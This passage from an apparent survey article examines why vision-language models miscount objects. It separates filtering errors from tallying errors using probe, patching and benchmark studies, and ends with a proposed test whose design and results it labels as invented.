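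In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) mixed tokens from two versions of a picture to try to separate the effect of the object's tokens from that of the background's. One version was the original, and in the other they used an object detector to find what the question mentioned and blacked out everything else. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 78.7% with the original picture and 81.9% with the blacked-out one. Combining object tokens from the original with background tokens from the blacked-out version gave 81.5%, and the reverse combination gave 79.1%.

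Most of the gain came from clearing the background tokens before the language part received them. Clean object tokens should have helped most if neighbouring objects had contaminated the object's tokens inside the encoder. Dey and colleagues conclude that the language part is the main source of the problem.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. On CV-Bench, which relies more on spatial relations, the two mixtures differed by 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, when the object in the question is absent and the detector finds nothing, the whole picture goes black, which almost reveals the answer. Neither benchmark specifically tests whether models match colours to shapes.

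Cui and colleagues found the position signal in the visual tokens, so the encoder had not lost it, and making the signal stronger removed many errors. This does not settle which of the two explanations is right, because a stronger signal could help whether the encoder's signal was faint or the language part of the model used it poorly.

A model can do worse when it receives one vector per object, even though such a vector might be expected to help by joining colour and shape in advance. Dey and colleagues tested four methods that compress a picture into a handful of these vectors, called slots, usually seven. With the language model Vicuna 7B and a DINOv2 encoder, accuracy at locating the object that a phrase describes fell from 67.4% with ordinary patch tokens to between 35.5% and 45.1% with slots. Raising the number of slots to 144 in one of the methods did not close its gap on other tests.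 The slots had lost detail, including much of the information about position. Inside the language model, the position signal for the described object reached a correlation of about 0.25 when the model received patch tokens, but stayed below 0.13 when it received slots.

In the standard design, the encoder also processes the picture without access to the question, so it cannot favour red circles over anything else. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* reports an experiment with a vision transformer that does receive the question. Its middle layers learned to separate scenes that contain the object the question asks about from scenes that don't, and the network also located the object within its visual part.

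## How do filtering errors differ from errors in counting itself?

A model makes a counting error when it picks out the right objects but tallies them wrongly or produces the wrong number word. It makes a filtering error when it picks out the wrong objects. Suppose a model answers 6 for the five red circles in the example picture. If it picked out only the five circles, it made a counting error, but if it also included a red square, it made a filtering error and counted its selection correctly.

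Let T be the set of targets, S the set of objects the model selects, and ŷ its answer. The total error splits into two parts:

ŷ − |T| = (ŷ − |S|) + (|S| − |T|).

The error in a model's final count is the sum of a counting error and a filtering error. The counting error is the model's answer minus the number of objects it selected. The filtering error is the number of objects it wrongly included minus the number it missed. If a model should count five circles but also selects a red square and then answers 7, it is off by 2, with each error contributing 1. If it answers 5, the two errors cancel and the answer is correct.

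One kind of error is hard to classify as filtering or counting. A model that merges two touching red circles into one selects four objects instead of five, which counts as a miss under the formula even though the model did not misjudge any colour or shape. Plain counting tests include such mistakes, so their scores do not measure tallying alone. CountQA's falling scores at higher true counts are similarly ambiguous, because a larger set gives a model more chances to merge or skip objects as well as to lose track of the number.

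A model that replies with a single number leaves no record of S. Researchers can recover it from the model's internal vectors or from marks the model draws on the picture. They can also bypass the picture by giving the model correct counts as text. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), accuracy was 99.4% with those counts and 40.8% from the image.

### Counting stones on a Go board

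Pang, Hou and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, measured filtering and counting separately. They showed models pictures of Go boards, which are 19-by-19 grids holding black and white stones, and asked for the number of black stones. The number of white stones differed from the number of black ones by up to 30, so the total area covered by stones did not reveal the answer. Each stone filled one patch of 14 by 14 pixels, so each visual token described a single position.

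The researchers trained a small model from scratch, with two layers in its image encoder and two in its language part, so that they controlled all its training data. In the first phase, they trained it to count a given character in strings of 361 characters, with up to 99 targets. In the second, they continued the text training and added counting black stones, but only on boards with 49 or fewer of them.

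| Targets | In the text training | In the picture training | Accuracy on text | Accuracy on pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 50–99 | Yes | No | 100% | 0% |
| 100–120 | No | No | Collapses | 0% |

The model could produce the number 75 and could count 75 characters, but it never gave the right answer for 75 stones.

To locate the failure, Pang and colleagues trained a probe on the encoder's output. The probe reads one visual token and decides whether it holds a black stone. Adding up its decisions gives what they call the hidden number:

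N_H = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁),

where zᵢ is the vector for position i, and f is 1 if the probe detects a black stone and 0 otherwise. They then compared the hidden number with the true count, N_G, and the model's answer, N_P:

vision gap = |N_H − N_G|

language gap = |N_H − N_P|

If a board holds 75 black stones and the probe finds all 75 but the model answers 49, the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 26.

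The vision gap stayed at practically zero all the way to 120 stones, although the probe's training had also stopped at 49. The language gap jumped as soon as the count reached 50. The wrong answers clustered at 49, the largest number paired with a picture in the model's training data, and at small numbers such as 5 and 6, rather than scattering around the true number. Some replies were empty.

The model uses the features the probe detects. On boards with up to 49 stones, Pang and colleagues hid the tokens of a few black stones from the model's attention. With up to three hidden, the answer almost always fell by exactly that number. With five hidden, it fell by five about three quarters of the time, perhaps because hiding so many tokens disturbs the rest of the computation.

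They also tested whether the language part had any sense of the larger quantities. The model saw a board and a list of characters and had to say whether the two had the same number of targets. Guessing would score 50% and exact counting 100%. The model was trained on this task only with boards of up to 49 stones, but its accuracy stayed above 70% between 50 and 99 stones before falling to guessing level beyond 100. It therefore had usable, though inexact, information about quantities that it could not name.

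They conclude from these results that the model had learned separate number systems for pictures and text, with no reliable link between them. As evidence, they report that the attention heads critical for counting stones did not overlap with those critical for counting characters in 73.58% of cases. But the model's language part has only four attention heads, two in each layer, so the two sets could easily fail to overlap.

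The experiment shows that a model can register every object and still produce the wrong number, but it shows less about how often that happens in practice. The training never paired a picture with a number above 49, so the model was never taught to answer "75" to an image, and its text counting failed in the same way just past 99. The probe also detects stones only one at a time, and the researchers added up the detections themselves. Their total shows that the model's vectors contain what it needs to count, but not that the model had computed a total.

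### The same test on Qwen3-VL

Pang and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-VL-32B, a large open model trained on ordinary data. They shrank the board to 6 by 6, placed 0 to 20 black stones on it, and kept the number of white stones within five of the number of black stones. Each stone was exactly the size of one merged visual token. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step.

Accuracy on pictures began to fall above five stones and approached zero by 15, while accuracy at counting characters in text stayed above 50%. The vision gap averaged less than 0.1 stones, but the language gap grew quickly above four stones. Most errors on text were off by one in a consistent direction, whereas errors on pictures were spread widely on both sides of the true count, as if the model were estimating. Probes recovered the quantity with over 99% accuracy from the first 40 layers of the language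 part and with slightly lower accuracy from the last 20 or so.

This is better evidence about everyday models, because nobody had deliberately withheld the larger numbers. But the "language gap" includes every error made after the encoder, not just mistakes in the tally, so it could include a failure to leave out white stones. If Qwen3-VL counted a few white stones along with the black ones, the language gap would grow even though the encoder's output was perfect. Testing boards with only black stones would show how much of the gap the white ones cause.

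### Do the white stones test a filter?

Counting black stones among white ones is a filtered count, where E is the set of all stones and P(e) is "e is black". The near-zero vision gap therefore shows that the encoder keeps enough information to apply a colour filter, at least when the colours are black and white and each stone has its own token.

The task does not test binding, because all the stones have the same shape and the model does not need to match colours to shapes. If it swapped the colours of a black stone and a white stone, the number of black stones would stay the same. The swap could not be detected from the hidden number either, because one false inclusion and one miss cancel in the sum. In the red-circle picture, by contrast, swapping the colours of a red square and a blue circle creates an extra target.

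Aligning stones with tokens also removes a likely cause of confusion in ordinary pictures, where one token may cover parts of several objects. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that real counting can require a filter, such as "count the red apples but ignore the green ones", and that their boards don't capture this difficulty. Their result is a reason to expect tally errors as well as filtering errors, but it cannot show that filtering errors are rare.

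### Newer models on dots and photographs

The stronger models of late 2026 can count much higher before they fail. *Give the Model a Finger* found that exact-match scores stayed at 80% or more up to 3 dots for Grok 4.20, 7 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pang and colleagues argue that more data alone will not fix counting and that models need a built-in link between the two number systems. The Gemini results show that today's general-purpose models can name large numbers from simple pictures, but they don't refute that argument, since Google may have changed more than the data.

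In one comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact count for all 50 dot pictures, which had up to 60 dots, but for only 52% of 100 photographs with 8 to 80 objects. Because it named the right number for every dot picture, its mistakes on the photographs more likely come from finding and separating the objects than from naming the number.

The same study made S partly visible by letting models place numbered tags on the objects. Qwen3-VL-8B's total matched its number of tags in 95.1% of runs, but it left 46.6 of every 100 objects untagged. Almost all of its errors were in selecting objects, though the tool numbered the tags, so the model only had to read off the last one. Grok 4.5's total matched its tags in only 37.3% of runs. This may not be a tally error, because Grok's tags landed about 18 times farther from the objects than Gemini 3.7 Flash's, and a model that places tags so inaccurately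 may do better to answer from the picture.

### Which layers and heads do the counting?

In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi and colleagues also trace the errors to a late stage of the model. Their basic pictures contained one to nine identical shapes on a black 9-by-9 grid. Five text-generating models averaged 61.0% correct, ranging from 45.7% for LLaVA-Interleave to 74.9% for PaliGemma 2. The researchers then trained linear classifiers to predict the true count from the vectors at successive layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, the classifier for the last token's final vector was almost perfect, but the model's output layer, which turns that same vector into a score for each possible next word, was about 30 points less accurate. The other text-generating models behaved similarly.

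This suggested retraining only the output layer. Doing so on ten other kinds of shape raised the five models' average accuracy from 61.0% to 78.1%, with the largest gain, 21 points, in InternVL3. On photographs the same method added 4.5 points. Retraining removed less than half of the errors, though it should have removed nearly all of them if the final vector really holds an almost perfect count. One likely reason is that the classifiers were trained and tested on the same kinds of shape, while the output layer was tested on kinds it had not been trained on.

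Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Counting Circuits*. They argue that such simple pictures make the classifiers unreliable, because a linear classifier can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed the input. When identical shapes appear on a plain background, a classifier can learn to infer their number from the total coloured area, whether or not the model works out a count.

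Che and colleagues changed the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL 7B to see how its answer changed. They made pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of black dots, for example three and five, and ran the model on both. Then they copied vectors from the five-dot run into the three-dot run, one layer at a time. If the answer changes from 3 to 5, the copied vectors carry the count at that layer.

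The visual tokens carried information about the count up to about layer 15 of 28. Between layers 15 and 22, this information moved to the last token of the prompt, whose influence peaked at layer 23. The correct digit became the model's top candidate only in layers 27 and 28. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL showed the same shift, but in LLaVA-1.5 the count did not pass through the last prompt token.

Che and colleagues narrowed this down further by copying the output of single attention heads. Only 43 of the 784 heads (5.5%) clearly affected the count. The heads that move visual information into the text stream are mostly in layers 18 to 24. The three most influential heads are in layer 26 and read most of their information from the text stream, where earlier layers had already placed it. When the researchers translated each head's output into words, the top word for one of these three was the correct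 number 77% of the time.

Colour recognition and counting depend on mostly different heads. Che and colleagues identified the 20 most important heads for each of several tasks. Naming a colour shared very few of its heads with any other task, whereas counting shared over a third with reasoning tasks. A fault in handling colour could therefore leave the counting heads intact, and vice versa. But their colour task showed one shape at a time and asked for its colour. Using colour to decide which of 20 shapes to count may rely on other heads, including some of the counting ones.

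Two other studies also found that number information is present before the answer goes wrong. Fu and colleagues tested seven open models and found it in the early layers of the image encoder. The stronger and weaker models differed mainly in the later layers of the language part. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained one set of probes to predict the true count of one to nine objects and another to predict the model's answer. The probes for the true count reached their best accuracy in earlier layers, and the two sets used largely different directions in the model's internal vectors.

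El-Shangiti and colleagues then pushed the vectors along the direction for the true count, which raised accuracy, while random pushes of the same size lowered it. This shows that the direction influences the answer, but not that the model had the right count available, because the researchers used the true answer to choose which way to push.

None of these experiments on layers and heads included objects that the model had to leave out of the count, so the "counting" layers and heads are those that handle plain counting. The studies support the view that the error arises in late layers, when the model names the number, but they don't show where a model applies a filter or whether the same late layers would fail on a filtered question.

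### Similar objects affect the two tasks differently

Another way to separate counting from filtering is to find a change in the picture that helps one and harms the other. Similarity between objects is the best candidate, and Campbell and colleagues studied its effect on plain counting.

One study asked GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Ultra and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to count all the objects in pictures of 1 to 20. The objects in a picture either were identical, shared a shape but each had a different colour, shared a colour but each had a different shape, or all differed in both. Accuracy was very high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. Overall, it was highest when the objects all differed in both colour and shape, lowest when they were identical, and in between when they shared one feature.

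Filtering errors should follow a different pattern, peaking when a model asked for red circles must reject red squares and blue circles. If all 20 shapes in a picture are red circles, the model has nothing to reject. If all 20 differ, only one can be a red circle, and few of the others resemble it closely.

| Picture of 20 shapes | Counting all the shapes | Counting the red circles |
|---|---|---|
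| 20 red circles | Hardest | No distractors to reject |
| 5 red circles, 6 red squares, 9 blue circles | In between | Hardest |
| 20 different colours and shapes | Easiest | One target, few look-alikes |

Replacing some identical circles with half-matching shapes should therefore make a plain count easier and a filtered count harder. If filtering errors were only counting errors, the change would make both counts easier or both harder. The table's first column extends Campbell and colleagues' results to these pictures, and the second is a prediction supported by other experiments, so the table does not report a single test.

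### How sound is the plain-counting half?

Campbell and colleagues attribute their result to interference between objects that share features. But a binding error in the usual sense, such as swapping the colours of a red square and a blue circle, cannot change a plain count, because the model still has two objects. Interference can change a plain count only if it makes the model merge objects, skip them or count them twice, which are errors in separating the objects or tallying them.

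The prompt may also explain the result, because it told the models to describe each object before giving the total. In a list such as "red circle, blue star, green heart", every entry is different, so a model can tell which objects it has already covered. It can't do this with 15 identical entries, and could easily write 14 or 16. Variety would then help a model that lists the objects, but perhaps not one that answers directly.

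Fu and colleagues offer a check, because their models chose a number without describing anything. Each picture showed apples, butterflies or human figures, with up to five versions of that category. The researchers then removed visual detail step by step while keeping the objects' positions and sizes the same. They asked "How many objects are in this image?", a question with no filter.

| Objects in the picture | Four stronger models | Three weaker models |
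|---|---|---|
| Detailed images | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Coloured silhouettes | 72.1% | 18.2% |
| Coloured dots | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Grey dots | 80.9% | 17.8% |

The stronger models did best on grey dots, the plainest objects, which is the opposite of what Campbell and colleagues' result suggests. The trend isn't smooth, though, because accuracy was higher on the detailed images than on the silhouettes. No picture with many objects had all of them different, so the test didn't include the condition in which Campbell and colleagues' models did best. The choice of model explained far more of the variation in accuracy than the type of picture did, with effect sizes of 0.325 and 0.005.

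Che and colleagues' basic tests, which asked only for the number, gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was right 76.1% of the time on one to ten identical black dots and 53.7% of the time on polygons of random colours and shapes. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 73.2% on the dots and 70.3% on the polygons, while LLaVA-1.5 7B did better on the polygons, with 33.3% against 24.1%. The polygons were also twice as wide as the dots and less regularly placed, so the tests differed in more than variety. Guo and colleagues also found that random colours helped some models and hurt others.

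*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* reports larger errors on multicoloured and patterned objects. The objects within each picture appear to be alike, so this result is more about texture than variety among the objects.

The evidence that variety makes plain counting easier therefore comes mainly from 2024 models that listed the objects first. For models that answer directly, variety seems to have a small effect, which can help or hurt.

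### The cost of objects that resemble the target

The evidence for the filtering half is stronger. It comes from an experiment in which Alghisi and colleagues added distractors to pictures of large magenta circles. Each picture had one, five or nine distractors, all of one kind, and the question was always how many magenta circles there were. The table gives the exact-match scores of the five models that generate text.

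| Model | No distractors | Small red stars | Large red stars | Large magenta stars | Large red circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 60.8% | 68.3% | 67.5% | 63.6% | 58.6% |
| LLaVA-Interleave 7B | 53.6% | 38.6% | 37.7% | 30.1% | 30.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 73.7% | 58.0% | 54.2% | 50.1% | 37.9% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 64.2% | 60.4% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 73.3% | 43.7% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 45.5% |
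| Average | 67.6% | 55.1% | 54.5% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

On average, accuracy fell more when the distractors looked more like the targets. Small red stars, which differ from the targets in colour, shape and size, lowered it by 12.5 points, and large red circles lowered it by 21.8. The correct count was the same in every condition, so counting errors alone cannot explain the difference unless distractors also disrupt counting. Two models did not follow this pattern, as Qwen2-VL did worst with the small red stars and InternVL3 improved with every distractor except the red circles.

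Even here, the models did not need to join colour to shape. When all the distractors are red circles, colour alone identifies the targets, and when they are magenta stars, shape does. The loss shows that similarity to the target harms filtered counting, but not that binding errors are the reason. The picture of red circles, red squares and blue circles would require models to join colour to shape.

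The errors also differ in direction. In HoloCount, Deng and colleagues found that nearly all models did well on basic counting, often scoring above 85%, but undercounted dense scenes. When pictures contained objects that resembled the target, accuracy fell sharply and the models overcounted. Undercounting is consistent with merging or skipping objects, and overcounting with including the wrong ones. Direction alone doesn't prove the cause, because a filter that rejects too many objects also lowers the count.

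### Could one kind of interference cause both?

A model's score on plain counting can't predict how well it will count only the objects that match a description. A picture of identical objects requires no filtering, so any miscount is a counting error. Adding objects that only partly match the description can cut accuracy by a third, even though the correct answer stays the same. This justifies measuring filtering and counting errors separately.

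Filtering errors and counting errors may share a cause. Haputhanthri and colleagues trace binding errors to interference between partly overlapping codes, and the same overlap could also cause errors in a plain count. Suppose a model uses a compositional code and adds the vectors of several objects together. With *r* for red and *c* for circle, five red circles add up to 5*r* + 5*c*. Nothing is attached to the wrong object, but the number is encoded only in the magnitude of the sum, which a network may read imprecisely. Five objects with different colours and shapes produce ten distinct patterns, which are easier to tell apart. A red square and a blue circle produce four distinct patterns, but a model may pair them wrongly and report a red circle that isn't there.

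On this account, a model describes identical objects correctly but gives an uncertain count, while for objects that only half match the target, the description itself is uncertain. A single weakness in keeping objects apart would produce both kinds of error. Assouel and colleagues found a weaker position signal when shapes shared features, which would fit this account because a model needs positions both to count identical circles one by one and to read each object's colour from the right place.

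The Go-board results suggest that interference is not the whole explanation. The stones were identical, each had its own token, and the encoder's output gave the correct total. The small model still answered wrongly above 49 stones, so it was not mixing up neighbouring objects. Restoring the position signal, as Assouel and colleagues did for their naming task, would test more directly whether filtering and counting errors share a cause. If lost positions cause both, restoring them should improve plain counts of identical circles as well as filtered counts in a mixed picture.

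## How can a test tell a perception failure from a numerical one?

In a perception failure, the model gets facts about the shapes wrong, for instance by merging two of them or giving one the wrong colour. A numerical failure is a wrong total for the right objects. Between perceiving the shapes and counting them, the model must check each one against the description, and tests differ in whether they treat errors in this step as perception failures or numerical ones.

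| Design | What stays the same | What it can show | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same picture, different question | Every shape and its position | Whether the wording of the question causes the errors | The correct answer usually changes too |
| Same question, different distractors | The targets and the correct answer | Whether the other objects cause the errors | Crowding often changes too |
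| Transcription before counting | The picture and the question | Whether the errors come before or after the model has written down what it sees | Writing things down may change how the model counts |
| Text version of the scene | The facts and the question | Whether the model can do the rest without the picture | The text may do part of the counting |
| Probes of internal vectors | The model's ordinary run | Whether the information was present when the answer went wrong | The model may be unable to use it |

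### Changing the question or the picture

If a model counts all 20 shapes correctly but miscounts the red circles in the same picture, it can probably tell the shapes apart. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* also kept the picture the same across questions, but its pictures appear to contain no distractors. With distractors, the correct answer changes with the question, from 20 for all the shapes to 5 for the red circles, which can hide how much accuracy the model loses by filtering.

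For *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,586 pictures in which something suggests a wrong count, such as six bottles in packaging printed with "24", and recorded that wrong count in advance. They asked each question in two forms with the same correct answer, once plainly and once with a cue that names the counting rule, such as an instruction to ignore printed numbers. On the plain questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the correct count 43.1% of the time and the suggested wrong count 40.2% of the time. With the cue, those figures were 65.2% and 17.0%.

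A cue that gives the counting rule adds nothing to the picture, so a model that succeeds with it was able to see and count the objects. If it failed without the cue, it probably counted the wrong things. The right cue added 22.1 points for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.1 for an instruction to count carefully and 1.7 for a cue meant for a different kind of picture, so extra effort explains little of the gain. In five of the seven groups of pictures, including the one where the wrong count comes from objects that resemble the target, the right cue added between 10.8 and 32.1 points on average. On dense fields of objects, it added only 1.7 points, so knowing the rule was not enough there.

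The gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary pictures, because the researchers kept only pictures that three strong models had all miscounted. Some plain questions are also ambiguous. Changing "are there" to "are visible" raised Gemini 3.8 Flash from 32.9% to 39.6%. "Red circles" is less ambiguous, so if telling a model to leave out red squares still helped, the model had probably not been applying the whole description.

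A test can change the distractors while keeping the question and the correct answer the same. Distractors that share one feature with the target, as in conjunction search, show whether a model has difficulty using two features at once. But changing the distractors often changes the crowding too, as it did in Guo and colleagues' pictures. Greying out the surroundings, as in MIMO-Bench, also shows the model where the target is.

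Another test changes the picture but keeps the question the same, so the wording cannot explain a difference in the results. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared pictures of familiar things with versions edited to have an unfamiliar count, such as a pig with an extra leg. They asked each model for the number and, separately, for a box around every leg. If the number of boxes changes and the answer does not, the model has detected the extra leg but not used it in its answer.

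Qwen3-VL 8B drew the right number of boxes on 95 of 332 such counting questions, but gave the right number in words on only 7 of those 95. The other 88 look like failures to use what the model had seen. Some of the 95 may be luck, because the scoring checked the number of boxes but not their positions. A model can also fall back on the usual number of legs for a pig, but there is no usual number of red circles.

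### Writing down the scene, or replacing it with text

In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) split each question into two parts and tested them separately. One set of 33,723 questions about rendered solids required the model to compare, add or subtract two counts. The researchers first asked for the two counts alone, then gave the true counts as text and asked for the result, and finally asked the whole question about the picture.

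| Model | Both counts right | Right when given the counts | Whole question right | Whole question wrong although both parts were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 56.3% | 94.5% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| Molmo2 7B | 20.9% | 99.0% | 32.4% | 57.7% |

The last column covers only the questions where the model got both parts right. The model still got the whole question wrong more than half the time, which Wang and colleagues call a composition failure. Composition failures account for 46.1% of Qwen's errors on the whole question and 17.7% of Molmo's. Most of the remaining errors come from wrong counts.

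The method treats counting as part of perception. If a model picks out the right solids but adds them up wrongly, the test records a failure to extract information from the picture. Molmo also gave more correct final answers than correct pairs of counts, so some of its correct answers must have been based on wrong counts. This can easily happen by luck when the question asks which of two numbers is larger.

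The same problem affects any test that replaces the picture with text, because the text determines which steps are left for the model. If the text lists the colours and forms of all 20 shapes in the example picture, the model must still find the matches and count them. If it lists only the five red circles, the model only has to count them. If it reads "there are five red circles", the model only has to repeat the number. Ding and colleagues used a sentence of this last kind in their counting test, so the 100% that both of their models scored doesn't show whether the models can count.

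Probes avoid these choices because they read the vectors from the model's ordinary run. The hidden-number probe in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* found the right number of stones where the model gave a wrong one. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, and a study of coloured cubes shows that a failed probe is even weaker evidence.

### Counting cubes of every colour

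*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* combined a text version of its task, a probe and a change of picture. Each of its 100 test objects is made of 10 to 15 coloured cubes joined together, and the model sees it from two opposite sides. The model must give the number of cubes in each of 12 colours, including zeros, and the answer is correct only if all 12 numbers are. Thirty people each answered one question, and 93.3% of them were right. The best of the 16 models, Gemma 4 31B with thinking switched on, was right 7.2% of the time. GPT-5, Grok 4.20 and two Gemini 3 models scored between 1% and 6%. The study did not test the newer GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

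This is filtered counting by colour alone. All the pieces are cubes, so a model never has to match a colour to a shape.

Requiring 12 correct numbers is strict. An object has 7.7 colours on average, so if a model counted each of those correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes and no errors on the absent colours, it would get only about 45% of the objects right. Without thinking, the 12 open models gave the right number for only 32.5% of the colours present, although the true number averaged just 1.5 cubes. They overcounted 52.7% of these colours and undercounted 14.8%. The researchers suggest that models may count a cube twice when it is visible from both sides.

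The researchers then asked about one colour at a time, so the model didn't have to keep 12 numbers apart. Average accuracy on the colours present barely changed, at 33.2%, but individual models ranged from a gain of 26 points for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to a loss of 33 for Gemma 4 E4B. The models also made more false inclusions, reporting at least one cube of an absent colour 50% of the time, up from 22% when they answered for all the colours together. When the researchers combined each model's 12 separate answers, no model got a single object completely right.

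Changing the picture helped much more. When the researchers drew the same cubes as separate flat tiles and asked Qwen3.5-27B for the same 12 numbers, its accuracy rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Most of the remaining errors came from reporting one gold tile as yellow. Treating gold and yellow as the same colour in scoring raised accuracy to 89.8% on the tiles, but only to 6.0% on the cubes. So the model could sort tiles by colour and count them, and its trouble with the cubes came from something in the 3D views. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the tiles removed the overlaps and the second view and spread the pieces out, all at once.

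A probe can fail to recover information that is present. Probes that read an average of the visual vectors, trained on the benchmark's 100 objects, recovered all the colour counts for at most 3.5% of objects, about as poor a result as the models' own. A probe that could select which visual tokens to read, trained on 800 objects, recovered all the counts for 65.0% of objects from the vectors that enter Qwen3.5-27B's language part. Its scores were still rising as the researchers added training objects. Most of the information had therefore reached the language part, which failed to use it. This is a perception failure in the everyday sense, since the model has the wrong facts about the cubes, but the image encoder is not the main cause.

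The text version addresses a different question. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 800 more objects, which raised its score on the 12 counts to 68.6%. They then asked it which colours were most common.

| How the trained model received the information | Named the most common colours |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 35.0% |
| Its own colour counts as text | 74.2% |
| The true colour counts as text | 99.0% |

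When the model's own counts were all correct, it correctly answered 99.4% of these questions from the text but only 40.8% from the picture. The text already gave the counts, so the 99.4% shows that the model can find the largest number in a list, not that it can add correctly. The comparison establishes a composition failure, because the model could produce the right counts and compare counts but often failed to do both when it answered from the picture.

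### Counting things that nobody can point to

Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, asked Google's Gemini and Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL two questions about each line drawing in a test set. Many of the drawings are grids of numbered dots joined by lines, with some lines missing. One question is how many spanning trees there are, which are sets of lines that connect every dot without forming a loop. Another is how many simple paths there are, which are routes from one corner to the opposite one that visit no dot twice. One four-by-five grid has 324,268 spanning trees and 200 simple paths.

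These problems require computation, since someone who saw every line perfectly would still need a method to work out the number of trees. With red circles, only a short count remains once the right shapes are found. The numerical step is therefore much harder in Liu's test than in filtered counting, so the share of numerical errors in one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

Liu asked the model to list every line in the drawing before it answered. If the list was wrong, the model had misread the drawing. If the list was right but the answer was wrong, the error was numerical. As a control, Liu replaced the drawing with the exact list of lines. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort made 144 errors on 392 questions, and its list was exact in 115 of them. The other 29 errors do not show which kind of failure occurred, because the model also got those questions wrong when given the exact list.

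Liu then made one transcription for each of 384 pictures and worked out the answers from it. On the 921 questions about these pictures, computation alone caused 389 errors, misreading alone caused 1, and both contributed to 23. For every tenfold increase in the true answer, the odds of an exact answer fell by a factor of 2.38.

The diagnosis depends on the model and its tools. Gemma 4 31B, running without thinking, misread the drawing on more than 40% of the harder questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed mainly at computing, but once it could write programs, it failed mainly at reading the drawing. On 60 questions about larger grids, no model answered any correctly by reasoning in text. Programs that Gemini wrote from the exact list of lines solved 57, but programs it wrote from the picture solved only 6.

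One of Liu's questions does resemble object counting. It asks how many separate black patches are in a small grid of black and white cells, with answers from 2 to 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered all 40 correctly, so there were no errors to diagnose.

Liu's paired questions also show why the size of the correct answer matters. Counting simple paths is in theory much harder than counting spanning trees, but Gemini did about equally well on both because the path counts were far smaller. Liu also compared 80 pairs of questions with answers of similar size. When a model got exactly one question in a pair right, it was the theoretically easier one only 60% of the time. Liu concludes that comparisons that ignore answer size mostly measure answer size.

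### A minimal test for filtered counting

No study described so far both compares unfiltered, one-feature and two-feature questions that have the same correct answer and records which objects the model counted. A small test could do both. The design below and all its model results are invented.

The test starts from the example picture, A in the table. Two more pictures have a shape at each of the same 20 positions and differ from A only in the shapes' colours and forms. A fourth has only the red circles from A.

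| Picture | Red circles | Red squares | Blue circles | Blue squares | Question whose answer is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0 | How many red circles? |
| B | 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 | How many red shapes? |
| C | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 | How many circles? |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | How many shapes? |

Pictures A, B and C each have 5 targets and 15 distractors, so they differ only in what the model must use to tell targets from distractors. Picture D has to be less crowded, because an unfiltered question about 20 shapes always has the answer 20. Each picture also gets the other three questions.

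A researcher would generate 200 such sets with different positions and vary the target number between sets, for instance from 3 to 9. If the target were always 5, a model that always answers "5" would score 100%. In the study of coloured cubes, three models given no picture answered "3" whenever they were asked how many floors were visible, and they were right 43% of the time.

The next table gives exact-match scores for three invented models on the matched questions.

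| Invented model | D: shapes | B: red shapes | C: circles | A: red circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 69% | 70% | 68% |
| Q | 96% | 71% | 95% | 69% |
| R | 96% | 95% | 94% | 70% |

With 200 sets, the margin of error on a score of 70% is about six points. Model P fails equally with and without a filter, so its problem is telling shapes apart or adding them up. Model Q fails whenever it must use colour. Model R can use colour or shape alone, but not both together. People expect this pattern from binding errors, but R would score the same if it bound everything correctly and then used only half of the description.

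Together, the answers to the four questions about picture A narrow down the possible faults. Each row below applies to a model that has one fault and makes the same mistake on every question.

| Invented fault | Shapes (20) | Red shapes (11) | Circles (14) | Red circles (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges two red circles | 19 | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Reads a red square as a circle | 20 | 11 | 15 | 6 |
| Swaps the colours of a red square and a blue circle | 20 | 11 | 14 | 6 |
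| Accepts a red square as a "red circle" | 20 | 11 | 14 | 6 |
| Adds up wrongly | 18 | 10 | 13 | 4 |

Misreading a shape changes the model's count of circles, and merging two shapes changes its total. A colour swap changes neither the count of red shapes nor the count of circles, so only the question about both colour and shape reveals it. But counting a red square as a red circle gives the same four answers as a colour swap. Merging shapes is also hard to tell apart from adding up wrongly, since only the answer for all the shapes differs.

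Asking the model to list the objects before giving a total would separate perception failures from numerical ones. The model writes one line per shape with its approximate position, colour and form, marks the lines it counts as red circles, and then gives the total. The researcher can use the positions to match each line to a real shape and find misses and false inclusions. The next table shows how the same five faults would appear in this list.

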